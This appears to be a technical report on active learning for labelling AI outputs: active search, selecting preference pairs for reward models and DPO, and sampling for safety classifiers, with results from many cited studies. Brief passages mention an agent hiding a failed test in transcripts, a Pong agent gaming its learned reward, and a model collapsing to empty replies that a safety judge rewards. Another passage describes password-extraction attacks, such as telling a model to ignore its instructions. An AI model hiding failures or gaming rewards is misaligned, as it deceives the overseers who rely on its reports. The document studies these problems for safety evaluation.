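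Step 3 somewhat overstates the value of the batch, but it avoids working through every possible combination of labels. The hardness result also applies here, so this policy isn't guaranteed to come near the optimum either.

In a drug search with nine target classes and 500 labels, the policy scored 23.4 on the logarithmic measure, compared with 19.1 for a greedy policy with the same goal and 13.8 for ENS. A search that found about 12 targets in every class would score 23.4, and one that found between three and four in every class would score 13.8. But aiming for variety reduced the total by about a third, from the 415 targets ENS found to 269. On a set of papers from nine publication venues, it reduced the total by only 6%. The exact shape of *f* seems to matter little, since policies that used the logarithm and the square root each did well on the other's measure.

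Whether new kinds of failure should count for more depends on the goal of review, and the algorithm takes the answer as an input. It also requires the number of classes in advance, as Nguyen and Garnett acknowledge. A developer can list phishing and disabled monitoring as classes, but a kind of harm that nobody has thought of has no class, so finding it earns no reward. A catch-all "other" class would help a little, but the second and third finds in it would count for less than the first, even if all three were unrelated.

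### A network that imitates the planner

ENS becomes slow in very large pools. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024) trained a small neural network to make the same choices faster, in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*. For each candidate, the network receives four numbers: its probability of being a target, the number of labels left, the summed probabilities of its nearest unlabelled neighbours, and the summed similarity of those neighbours to the candidate. The number of neighbours matches the remaining budget, so the network rates a candidate in a large, promising group higher when enough labels remain to exploit the group.

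The network learned from small artificial search problems. In each round, it ran its own searches and trained on the choices ENS would have made at each point. This taught it how to act in the situations its own mistakes led to.

With 100 labels for each of ten drug problems, the network found 85 targets on average, compared with 87 for ENS and 81 for the greedy policy. In a search for certain items among images of clothing, the network found 86, ENS 88 and the greedy policy 52. In a pool of 6.7 million compounds, where only 0.03% were targets, the network found 40 and the greedy policy 37. That prevalence is close to the 0.02% in the earlier million-output example, but each search started from one known target.

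Each choice in the largest pool took about 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. At 37 minutes each, choosing 2,000 labels one at a time would still take about 51 days of computing. Choosing in batches or from a smaller pool would shorten this.

### What AI outputs may not supply

None of these tests of ENS and its successors involved unsafe AI outputs. Jiang and colleagues warn in their 2018 paper that planning may hurt when the probability model is wrong, and the example with ten groups shows how. Suppose the ranker gives each group a 6% chance of being unsafe when the true figure is 0.5%. Unless the planner learns from its misses, it tests group after group and finds about 0.36 unsafe outputs on average with its ten labels. The greedy policy never tests the groups and finds 1.0 on average.

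Errors of this size are plausible with current safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 14 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for Qwen3Guard, a widely used classifier, and 9 points for the paper's own classifier. That classifier also converts scores to probabilities as if safe and unsafe text were equally common. If only 0.02% of outputs are unsafe, an output scored at 99% has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a safety filter's decision was right. On datasets they had not been trained on, even the best-calibrated model was off by about 20 points on average.

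The order of the scores is more reliable. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 risky prompts through a language model five times each, and 4,923 of them produced no unsafe response. When they ran those 4,923 another 150 times each, 16% produced at least one. Among the tenth that their ranking had put first, 41% did. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to those that had already failed worked almost as well. The gains were smaller with a second model, and the labels came from an automated judge that agreed with a human on 80% of responses. Still, the results suggest that failures cluster by topic, which a search needs, though Broadwater and Broadwater do not treat their scores as calibrated probabilities.

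Planning depends even more on the similarity measure, because testing a group makes sense only if one output's label is evidence about the others. Wording alone can mislead, as with the letter from the pretend grandson. *ProbeLLM* (2026) therefore groups failures by a description of the error as well as the input, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) uses the cause of an agent's failure, what triggered it, and how to correct it. Both start from failures that have already been diagnosed. A search has to measure similarity among outputs that nobody has read, so a language model would first have to guess what might be wrong with each one.

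In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult test questions by the meaning of their text, and 45% fitted into no group. When the grouping relied mainly on which of 18 models had failed each question, only 3% were left over. The questions were mostly about knowledge, mathematics and code, and a question that fits into a group may still be in the wrong one. But the result is a reason to doubt that off-the-shelf text similarity will sort unsafe outputs by kind.

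For safety, the worst grouping error is to treat a whole group as safe when some of its transcripts are not. Suppose 20 agent transcripts look nearly identical, and in three of them the agent has hidden a failed test. A rater who reads one at random will label it safe 85% of the time. The planner then lowers the scores of the other 19, and the more weight it gives the grouping, the less likely anyone is to read the three. Reading a second transcript reduces the chance of missing all three only to 72%, so when a group might hide something serious, the developer should not treat it as safe after only a couple of safe labels.

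## Choosing response pairs for preference labels

The methods described so far choose single outputs. Preference labels compare two responses to the same prompt, so the ranker has to choose from pairs, and 30 responses to one prompt make 435 pairs. Developers can use the labels to train a reward model, or to train a language model directly to write more of what people prefer.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a comparison from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. People are better at comparisons like this than at scoring answers out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people compared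 short video clips much more consistently than they scored them.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward *r* and assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference:

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Chess ratings work the same way. The developer fits the reward model by finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

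Predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every response's reward would leave them unchanged. Preference labels can therefore show that response A is better than response B, but not whether either is good.

### How much one comparison teaches

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. In practice, these might be the several thousand numbers with which a language model represents the prompt and response. Let *z* be the difference between the features of A and B, *θ* the unknown weights, and *p* the chance that A wins. The value of one label then follows in three steps:

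1. If *y* is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the log-likelihood of the label is *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).
2. Its derivative with respect to the weights is (*y* − *p*)*z*.
3. The average square of that derivative is *p*(1 − *p*)*zz*ᵀ, because *y* − *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*).

The last expression is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a label determines the weights. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when raters are equally likely to prefer either response, 0.09 when one response has a 90% chance of being preferred, and 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. If the features are the same, one label on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as 25 labels on pairs with a 99% favorite.

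The features matter too. Two copies of the same response have a perfectly even outcome, but *z* is zero and the label teaches nothing. *D-optimal design* takes both factors into account. It adds up the information from all the labelled pairs in a matrix *H* and picks the pair that most increases the determinant of *H*, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. A new pair multiplies the determinant by

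1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z*

The term *z*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*z* is large when the two responses differ in a way that earlier labels provide little information about. Suppose there are two features, length and accuracy, and the labels so far have provided 20 units of information about length and 1 about accuracy. If two responses differ by 1 in length alone and raters are equally likely to prefer either, labelling the pair adds 0.25 × 1/20, or 1.25%. If they differ by 1 in accuracy alone and one has a 90% chance of being preferred, the label adds 0.09 × 1/1, or 9%, which is about seven times as much even though the outcome is more predictable.

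In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) reach a similar rule in a different way. They note that a comparison provides at most one bit of information, and they choose pairs by the same measure as BALD, which is zero when every plausible reward model scores the two options equally. They tested this on simulated control tasks rather than language models.

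### Why recall has no meaning here

Document reviewers can aim for total recall because the collection contains some number *R* of relevant documents. Response pairs have no equivalent set to find, since raters can compare any pair and no pair is relevant in the way that a document is relevant to a lawsuit. A developer could define the set as all pairs the reward model gets wrong, but that set would change with every retraining, and one label might correct the model's predictions for thousands of pairs that nobody reads. The pool of pairs isn't fixed either, because a language model can always write more responses.

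Researchers instead measure how well models trained with the labels perform. They report a reward model's accuracy on pairs kept out of training, scores on standard benchmarks, or a *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's responses to reference responses.

### Disagreement between reward models

Preference learning for deep neural networks used active selection from early on. Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They used query by committee to choose which pairs of clips people compared. Their system trained three reward models on different random resamples of the labels, drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it showed to a person, and chose those on which the models' predictions varied most.

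With 700 human labels per task, the robots learned almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. But in tests with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. They called selection by disagreement a crude approximation to selecting by the value of a label.

The timing of the labels seems to have mattered more. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, some agents learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless rallies.

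### Pairs with a confident prediction

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, chose pairs for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable and the other one less so. The language model then has an implicit reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x*:

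*β* × log(probability of *y* now / probability of *y* before training)

where *β* is a constant. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, their combined method works as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random. For each, sample eight responses to estimate the entropy of the model's output, and keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
2. Write two responses to each of these prompts, and calculate the difference between their implicit rewards.
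3. Label the 128 pairs with the largest differences, whichever response is ahead.
4. Retrain the original model on all the labels so far, and start again.

Step 3 is close to the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because a large difference means the model already predicts a clear winner. Muldrew and colleagues argue that these pairs are valuable when the prediction is wrong. DPO weights each pair by the probability the model assigned to the losing response. If the model assigned one response a 95% chance of winning, the weight is 0.95 when it loses and 0.05 when it wins.

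That argument can't be the whole explanation. An even pair has a weight of 0.5 whichever response wins, so a 95% pair gets more weight on average only if the model is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. Pairs with a large difference in implicit reward probably also contain responses that really differ, which gives DPO more to learn from.

The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters each. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The table shows win rates, averaged over nine runs, against the untrained model for film reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

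| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Reward difference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting pairs by reward difference helped, though on film reviews its lead over random selection shrank from six points to two as labels accumulated. Adding the entropy step made no consistent difference, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

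Neither step stops a batch from filling with similar prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this by favouring pairs on which the reward model is uncertain and whose prompts differ from those already labelled.

### Pairs with an undecided winner

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair. They object that standard designs look only at how uncertain each reward difference is, even when the winner is already clear. Their practical rule picks the pair with the highest value of

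half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated reward difference

The value is positive only if the interval includes zero, meaning that either response could still be the better one. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width of the interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A rule based on width alone picks pair 1, where one response is almost certainly better. Uncertainty sampling picks pair 2, whose difference is already known quite precisely. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 3.

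In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a width-based rule. Suppose there are 100 pairs that each test a separate feature, and the true reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width-based rule needs about 10,000 labels to get every winner right, while Zhao and Jun's needs about 200. The width-based rule needs more because raters must keep labelling all 100 pairs until the winner of the hardest one is clear.

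The rule was tested on human preference labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A fixed language model with 2 billion parameters supplied the features, and only a linear reward model on top of it was trained. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the pairs chosen by the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

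Zhao and Jun then used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models rated the picks made with the new rule as better, but the lead over D-optimal design was smaller than the lead over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model with the resulting rewards, so their results do not show how much a better reward model would improve one.

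### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs from a much more varied set of responses. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families wrote responses. A set of small reward models estimated each response's reward, with a range of uncertainty, and a selection rule chose two responses per prompt. A language model then labelled the pair by scoring both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions.

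Their two new rules look for a good response and a bad one:

- *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty ranges allow, from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's.
- *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random plausible reward for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.

Suppose the reward model's estimates for four responses are as follows:

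| Response | Estimated reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 to 3.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

DeltaUCB picks B and D, whose rewards could differ by up to 4.5. InfoMax, an older rule that selects the most uncertain comparison, picks A and B, because A's chance of beating B could be anywhere from 18% to 92%.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset of about 60,000 pairs. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks. Differences of less than 0.8 points in that column, or less than 2 points in the last column, could be due to chance.

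| Rule | Pairs it favours | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two responses likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | likely best and likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | largest possible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | a large and a small model's responses | 13.7 | 10.0 |

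DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. Some of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. Without that benchmark, the average gain was still 8.3 points with DRTS, compared with 3.6 with random selection. These methods reduce only the number of labels needed, because all 30 models still had to answer every prompt.

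DeltaQwen, which uses no preference labels, did best after DPO. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the contrast between strong and weak responses, and rather little from the preference information in labels. However, DeltaQwen's pairs produced poor reward models, and it did much worse with two other training methods.

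These results are consistent with the *p*(1 − *p*) term, which measures only what a label reveals about the reward. DPO also learns from the text of the two responses, so a pair can be useful even when the winner is obvious. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models, InfoMax no longer trailed random selection, though its small lead could have been chance.

### Random pairs are hard to beat

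The strongest evidence against active selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026). *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares random pairs with Muldrew and colleagues' two-step selection in *online* DPO, where the model being trained keeps writing new responses to compare. Oh and colleagues tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their labels came from judges ranging from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. They measured win rates against the starting model and accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

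Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. On the harmlessness task, each had the higher average win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. With GPT-5 as the judge on general instructions, random selection had a win rate of 54.7%, compared with 49.0% for active selection.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. That is a serious delay when another model supplies the labels within seconds. It would matter much less with human raters, who might need an hour to label a batch, but the wait would be worthwhile only if active selection improved the result.

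Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing collapses, in which a model loses much of its general ability. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, trained on random pairs lost an average of 10 points of benchmark accuracy under one judge and 12 under another. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. But each average covers only three runs, so one collapsed run can determine the result. On general instructions, models sometimes collapsed with active selection instead. Under the DeBERTa judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random pairs.

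The collapses also show that win rates can be misleading. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled responses were empty after 500 training steps, while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge was a reward model chosen for its focus on safety, and it presumably scored empty replies well because they contain nothing harmful.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, used models far smaller than the leading ones, and took every label from an AI judge. Their study is therefore good evidence against using that method by default, but little evidence about DRTS, DeltaUCB or Zhao and Jun's rule.

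### What might explain the different results

The most important difference is probably where the responses came from, because a selection rule can only use differences that exist in the pool. Oh and colleagues drew both responses in a pair from the same model, so there may have been few large gaps in quality to find. *ActiveUltraFeedback* drew on 30 models, so it could pair a response from one of the best with a response from one of the worst.

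Muldrew and colleagues also drew both responses from one model, yet they found a gain. They used at most 768 labels, whereas Oh and colleagues trained on sets of 10,000 examples. The gain on film reviews was already shrinking by 768 labels, so it might have disappeared by 10,000. Oh and colleagues suggest another reason, that newer models learn so much before preference training that almost any sample of pairs is enough to steer them.

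The choice of judge can also reverse the result. On general instructions, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models when DeBERTa was the judge, but active selection did for all three when the judge was Skywork, a stronger reward model. Collapses affected all three Skywork comparisons, so the reversal may reflect unstable training more than the value of the pairs.

A rule that relies on uncertainty needs a model that estimates it well. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models. The base model's size and earlier training had the most effect on accuracy and calibration. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they could have done better with models already tuned to predict rewards. It also distinguishes uncertainty about a reward from the reward difference that Muldrew and colleagues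 use. Two responses can have very different estimated rewards even when the model has little basis for either estimate.

*RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better choices of pairs, and none of these studies varied the response source, budget, judge and starting model together. For now, a developer would do well to collect responses from varied models, label a random set of pairs first, and adopt a selection rule only if it beats random selection on their own task.

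### Dividing a budget between labels and preferences

A developer can also buy direct labels, which judge one output on its own. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a budget between direct labels and preference labels. In its content moderation example, two AI models each give a post a risk score. A moderator can either take a quick look and say which score seems closer to the truth, or investigate the post to establish the true score, which costs more.

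If a preference costs 1 and a full investigation costs *ρ*, the budget *B* limits the total:

*ρ* × (number of investigations) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ *B*

With a budget of 2,000 and *ρ* = 10, the moderators could investigate 100 posts and give quick preferences on another 1,000. Investigating a post also settles the preference, since its true score shows which model was closer.

*Preference-Calibrated Active Learning* begins with a small set of fully investigated posts. It uses them to estimate how much each kind of label would reduce the error of the final estimate, given a post's features and its two risk scores. It then assigns each remaining post probabilities of receiving a full investigation, a preference alone or no label, and draws at random with those probabilities. The final estimate corrects for these probabilities, so posts that were more likely to be chosen don't distort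 it.

Some direct labels are essential. If the two risk scores are 0.2 and 0.4 and the moderator prefers 0.4, the true score must be above 0.3, but it could be 0.35 or 0.95. Dong and colleagues prove that without a meaningful share of direct labels, the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the truth, however many preferences the moderators give. Preferences are worth collecting only if they provide enough information for their cost.

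In a test on online requests, the method gave a more precise estimate of how hedging phrases relate to politeness than simpler ways of spending the budget did. Dong and colleagues derived the preferences from existing human scores, so they had none of the extra mistakes a hurried moderator would make. The method also aims to estimate a quantity, such as an average or a trend, not to train a reward model. But judging safety also requires direct labels, because a preference between two responses can't show whether either is safe.

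### Informative pairs with no unsafe responses

All the selection rules in this section are designed to choose pairs that are useful on average, and such pairs may contain almost no unsafe responses. If 0.02% of responses are unsafe, as in the earlier million-output pool, 2,000 pairs (4,000 responses) chosen without regard to safety contain 0.8 unsafe responses on average.

The rules could do better than that, but there is no particular reason to expect it. D-optimal design favours unusual differences between responses, and most unusual differences are harmless. DeltaUCB would tend to pick an unsafe response if the reward model already gave it a very low score, but the model is unlikely to do so before raters have labelled anything similar. Even when an unsafe response reaches a rater, the other response may be just as bad, and the label will still record one of them as better.

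The usual measures of success would not reveal the problem. At that prevalence, about 0.04% of random pairs contain an unsafe response. A reward model that scored the unsafe response higher in all of them would lose at most 0.04 percentage points of accuracy.

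## Choosing outputs for safety labels

Safety classifiers learn from direct labels of single outputs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest accounts of how a company chooses what to label. It describes the moderation classifier that OpenAI built in 2022, which scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. The classifier separately scored three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence.

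### OpenAI's moderation loop

Some of these categories were very rare. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, which is close to the 0.02% in the earlier million-output pool. OpenAI's loop worked as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest classifier.
2. Choose texts in three ways at once. Some come at random from the whole sample, some come at random from those that score above a threshold in any category, and some are the texts with scores nearest 0.5.
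3. Combine the three selections and reweight them by metadata, so that each group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size.
4. Have raters label the chosen texts, retrain the classifier, and start again.

The first rule keeps some ordinary traffic in the training data, the second resembles relevance feedback, and the third is uncertainty sampling. The square root in step 3 stops one source from dominating. For example, if the metadata identified the customer who sent each text, a customer with 10,000 selected texts would get 10 times the weight of one with 100, instead of 100 times. OpenAI also changed the mix of rules over time to favour the categories that most needed improvement.

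To start the loop, OpenAI needed examples of categories that public datasets barely covered, such as self-harm. It had GPT-3 write them from templates that specified details like the narrator, type of text and writing level. After several rounds of active learning, some subcategories still had very few real examples. OpenAI prompted the model with those examples to produce more, and raters labelled the results.

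### A 40% hit rate and 5% recall

Markov and colleagues compared this selection strategy with random sampling. Both methods started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and raters reviewed about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the actively chosen texts received at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones.

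The last column of the table isn't in the paper. It is calculated with the earlier formula, in which recall is enrichment times the share of the pool that people review (here 2,000 / 500,000, or 0.4%).

| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Enrichment | Implied recall per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 6.8% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 7.3% |
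| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 8.3% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 4.7% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 8.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 4.0% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 8.9% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 6.8% |

The 40% hit rate is the precision among the reviewed texts and doesn't measure recall. With the same hit rate, raters would have found every undesired text if the pool of 500,000 had contained only 810. At the rate in the random sample, the pool contained about 17,000, so raters found about 5% of them. Even if 2,000 texts had been selected and all were undesired, raters would have found only 12%.

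Low recall was acceptable here because OpenAI wanted the labels for training. But a company that reported the same 40% as evidence that its reviewers were catching unsafe outputs would badly mislead its readers.

The enrichment figures for the rarest categories are also rough. Three rounds of random sampling produced about 6,000 labels, and at a rate of 0.03%, only about two would be hateful threats. With so few cases, the true enrichment could plausibly be from about 6-fold to more than 100-fold.

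Markov and colleagues measured the classifier's quality by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall. After three rounds, active learning had improved this score more than random sampling had in every category, by up to ten times in rare ones. The exact size of the gain in rare categories is doubtful, because the validation set had only about 5,500 production texts. A random draw of that size would contain about five cases of self-harm, so either the scores for self-harm are noisy or the set was enriched with such cases too.

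In a separate experiment, the classifier scored 0.09 on self-harm when trained on about 90,000 public and 69,000 synthetic examples. Adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised the score to 0.62, which suggests that labels from a company's own traffic help considerably. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing those texts well.

Markov and colleagues also didn't test the three selection rules separately, so it isn't clear which helped most. They left out any rule for variety because of the computation it would require. That could matter within a category, since a model can score well on hate overall and still fail to recognise attacks on particular groups, as happened in Silcock and Löwe's experiment.

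### Google's confusable advertisements

Google's advertising teams have tried to get by with far fewer labels. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a loop for recognising advertisements that break Google's policies, such as clickbait:

1. A language model that has had no special training reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads.
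2. The system groups the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters, and does the same separately for those labelled "benign".
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the system finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels.
4. Human experts label these pairs. If there are too many, they get the pairs that cover the most ground.
5. The system splits the experts' labels at random into two sets, one for evaluating the model and the other for fine-tuning it.
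6. The fine-tuned model relabels the ads, and the loop repeats until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Krause and Chang measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 95% of ads are benign, a model that labels every ad benign agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. If two experts each label 40% of ads clickbait and agree on 90% of all ads, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.79.

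The experiments used two small models and two tasks. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, about 95% of which were benign. For the easier task, the new loop ran for six rounds and used about 400 expert-labelled ads for training and 250 for evaluation. For the harder task, it ran for five rounds and used about 250 for training and 150 for evaluation.

| Model and task | Kappa with about 100,000 crowd labels | Kappa with 250 to 400 chosen expert labels |
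|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65%. If the model and the experts each called 40% of the ads clickbait, the rise from 0.36 to 0.56 would mean their raw agreement went from 69% to 79%. The smaller model didn't improve, though it did equally well with a tiny fraction of the labels. Both models still agreed with the experts far less than the experts agreed with one another (0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one).

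These experiments reduced the training data by a factor of 250 to 400. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the ads well, because the baseline used different labellers as well as different ads. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on one task and 0.41 on the other. Krause and Chang report that the experts' labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. A fairer test of the selection method would have the experts label 400 ads chosen at random or by plain uncertainty sampling.

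The evaluation probably also favours the new loop. About 40% of the ads in the curated evaluation set were positive, but the baseline models were trained on data that was about 5% positive. They may have flagged too few ads simply because violations were rare in their training data.

As at OpenAI, a 40% share of positives is weak evidence of coverage. Clickbait makes up less than 1% of Google's production ads, and the untrained model misses much of it. Experts never review an ad that the model confidently labels benign if it is in a cluster with no clickbait nearby. Such an ad can't appear in the evaluation set either, so kappa could rise to the experts' level while the model still missed a whole kind of violation.

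Boundary labelling also works at a much smaller scale. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues collected 279,000 prompts from an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They wanted to sort the attacks by technique, such as asking for a hint, writing in another language, or telling the model to ignore its instructions. For each of nine techniques, they trained a simple classifier and repeatedly labelled the prompt nearest its decision boundary, stopping after 100 to 200 labels.

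They found their first examples by random sampling or, for rare techniques, by searching for prompts similar to a chosen text. They limited the pool to 1,000 prompts from each of 18 versions of the game, and usually to two per player in any level, so that persistent players and easy levels wouldn't dominate. Towards the end, the tool mostly picked edge cases, such as a prompt that mixed English with Arabic.

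### Outputs that an existing filter already catches

An existing filter can limit what the next classifier learns. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of unsafe outputs and the developer draws new training data only from what gets through. The data will contain the subtle cases and hardly any blatant ones. If the new classifier replaces the old filter, it may let blatant cases through because it was trained on so few.

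Another Google team deals with this by sampling from both sides of the filter. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for ads that are offensive only in combination with a search. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is harmless by itself but offensive when someone has searched for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. The training and test data include both ads that users saw and ads that existing systems had rejected, because a model built only on ads that users saw would miss what those systems already catch.

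To find more of the rare offensive cases, they also built a network that links similar ads. It judges similarity by the images and the pages the ads lead to, so it can connect ads that share a picture but have different wording. Starting with ads that people had labelled offensive, the system spread the label to neighbouring ads, then sampled borderline pairs of searches and ads around the ads that scored high enough. People labelled several thousand of these pairs. A large model learned from those labels, then labelled millions more pairs to train a smaller, faster model.

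In a live test, the smaller model cut the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80% compared with the previous classifier, at the same false-positive rate. An AI model judged the pairs. The new system also had a much stronger teacher model and a new design, so the result can't show how much the sampling contributed.

The same problem affects test sets. *AICompanionBench* (2026) is a benchmark of conversations with companion chatbots. Its developers used several language models to screen a large dataset, then had a person review 1,595 conversations that exactly four models had flagged as unsafe and 700 that at least five had flagged, keeping 2,123 after cleaning. This is an efficient way to find unsafe conversations, and the ones that only four models flagged are likely to be harder. But the benchmark leaves out harmful conversations that most of the models missed, so a safety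 classifier's recall is likely to be higher on the benchmark than in use.

### Spreading labels across the pool

Several safety projects group similar items into clusters before applying uncertainty sampling, so that one kind of borderline case can't fill the batch. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes safety classifiers built on Google's Gemma models, used this approach to cut a raw dataset to 15,000 examples for training and testing. Within the clusters, it favoured examples that an existing model scored nearest 0.5. It also kept 10% of the examples that the model was confident about, in case the model was wrong. This safeguard takes little effort, but it would find few errors if only one confident prediction in 10,000 were wrong.

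In *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) used clusters to decide which examples a language model should imitate. They trained classifiers to recognise posts about self-harm, emergencies, and medical, legal or financial advice in a pool of about 14,000 Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, a person labelled 20 posts, and GPT-3.5 wrote five variations on each. The best classifier had an F1 of 71.5 with clustered uncertainty sampling, 68.2 with plain uncertainty sampling and 66.0 with random selection.

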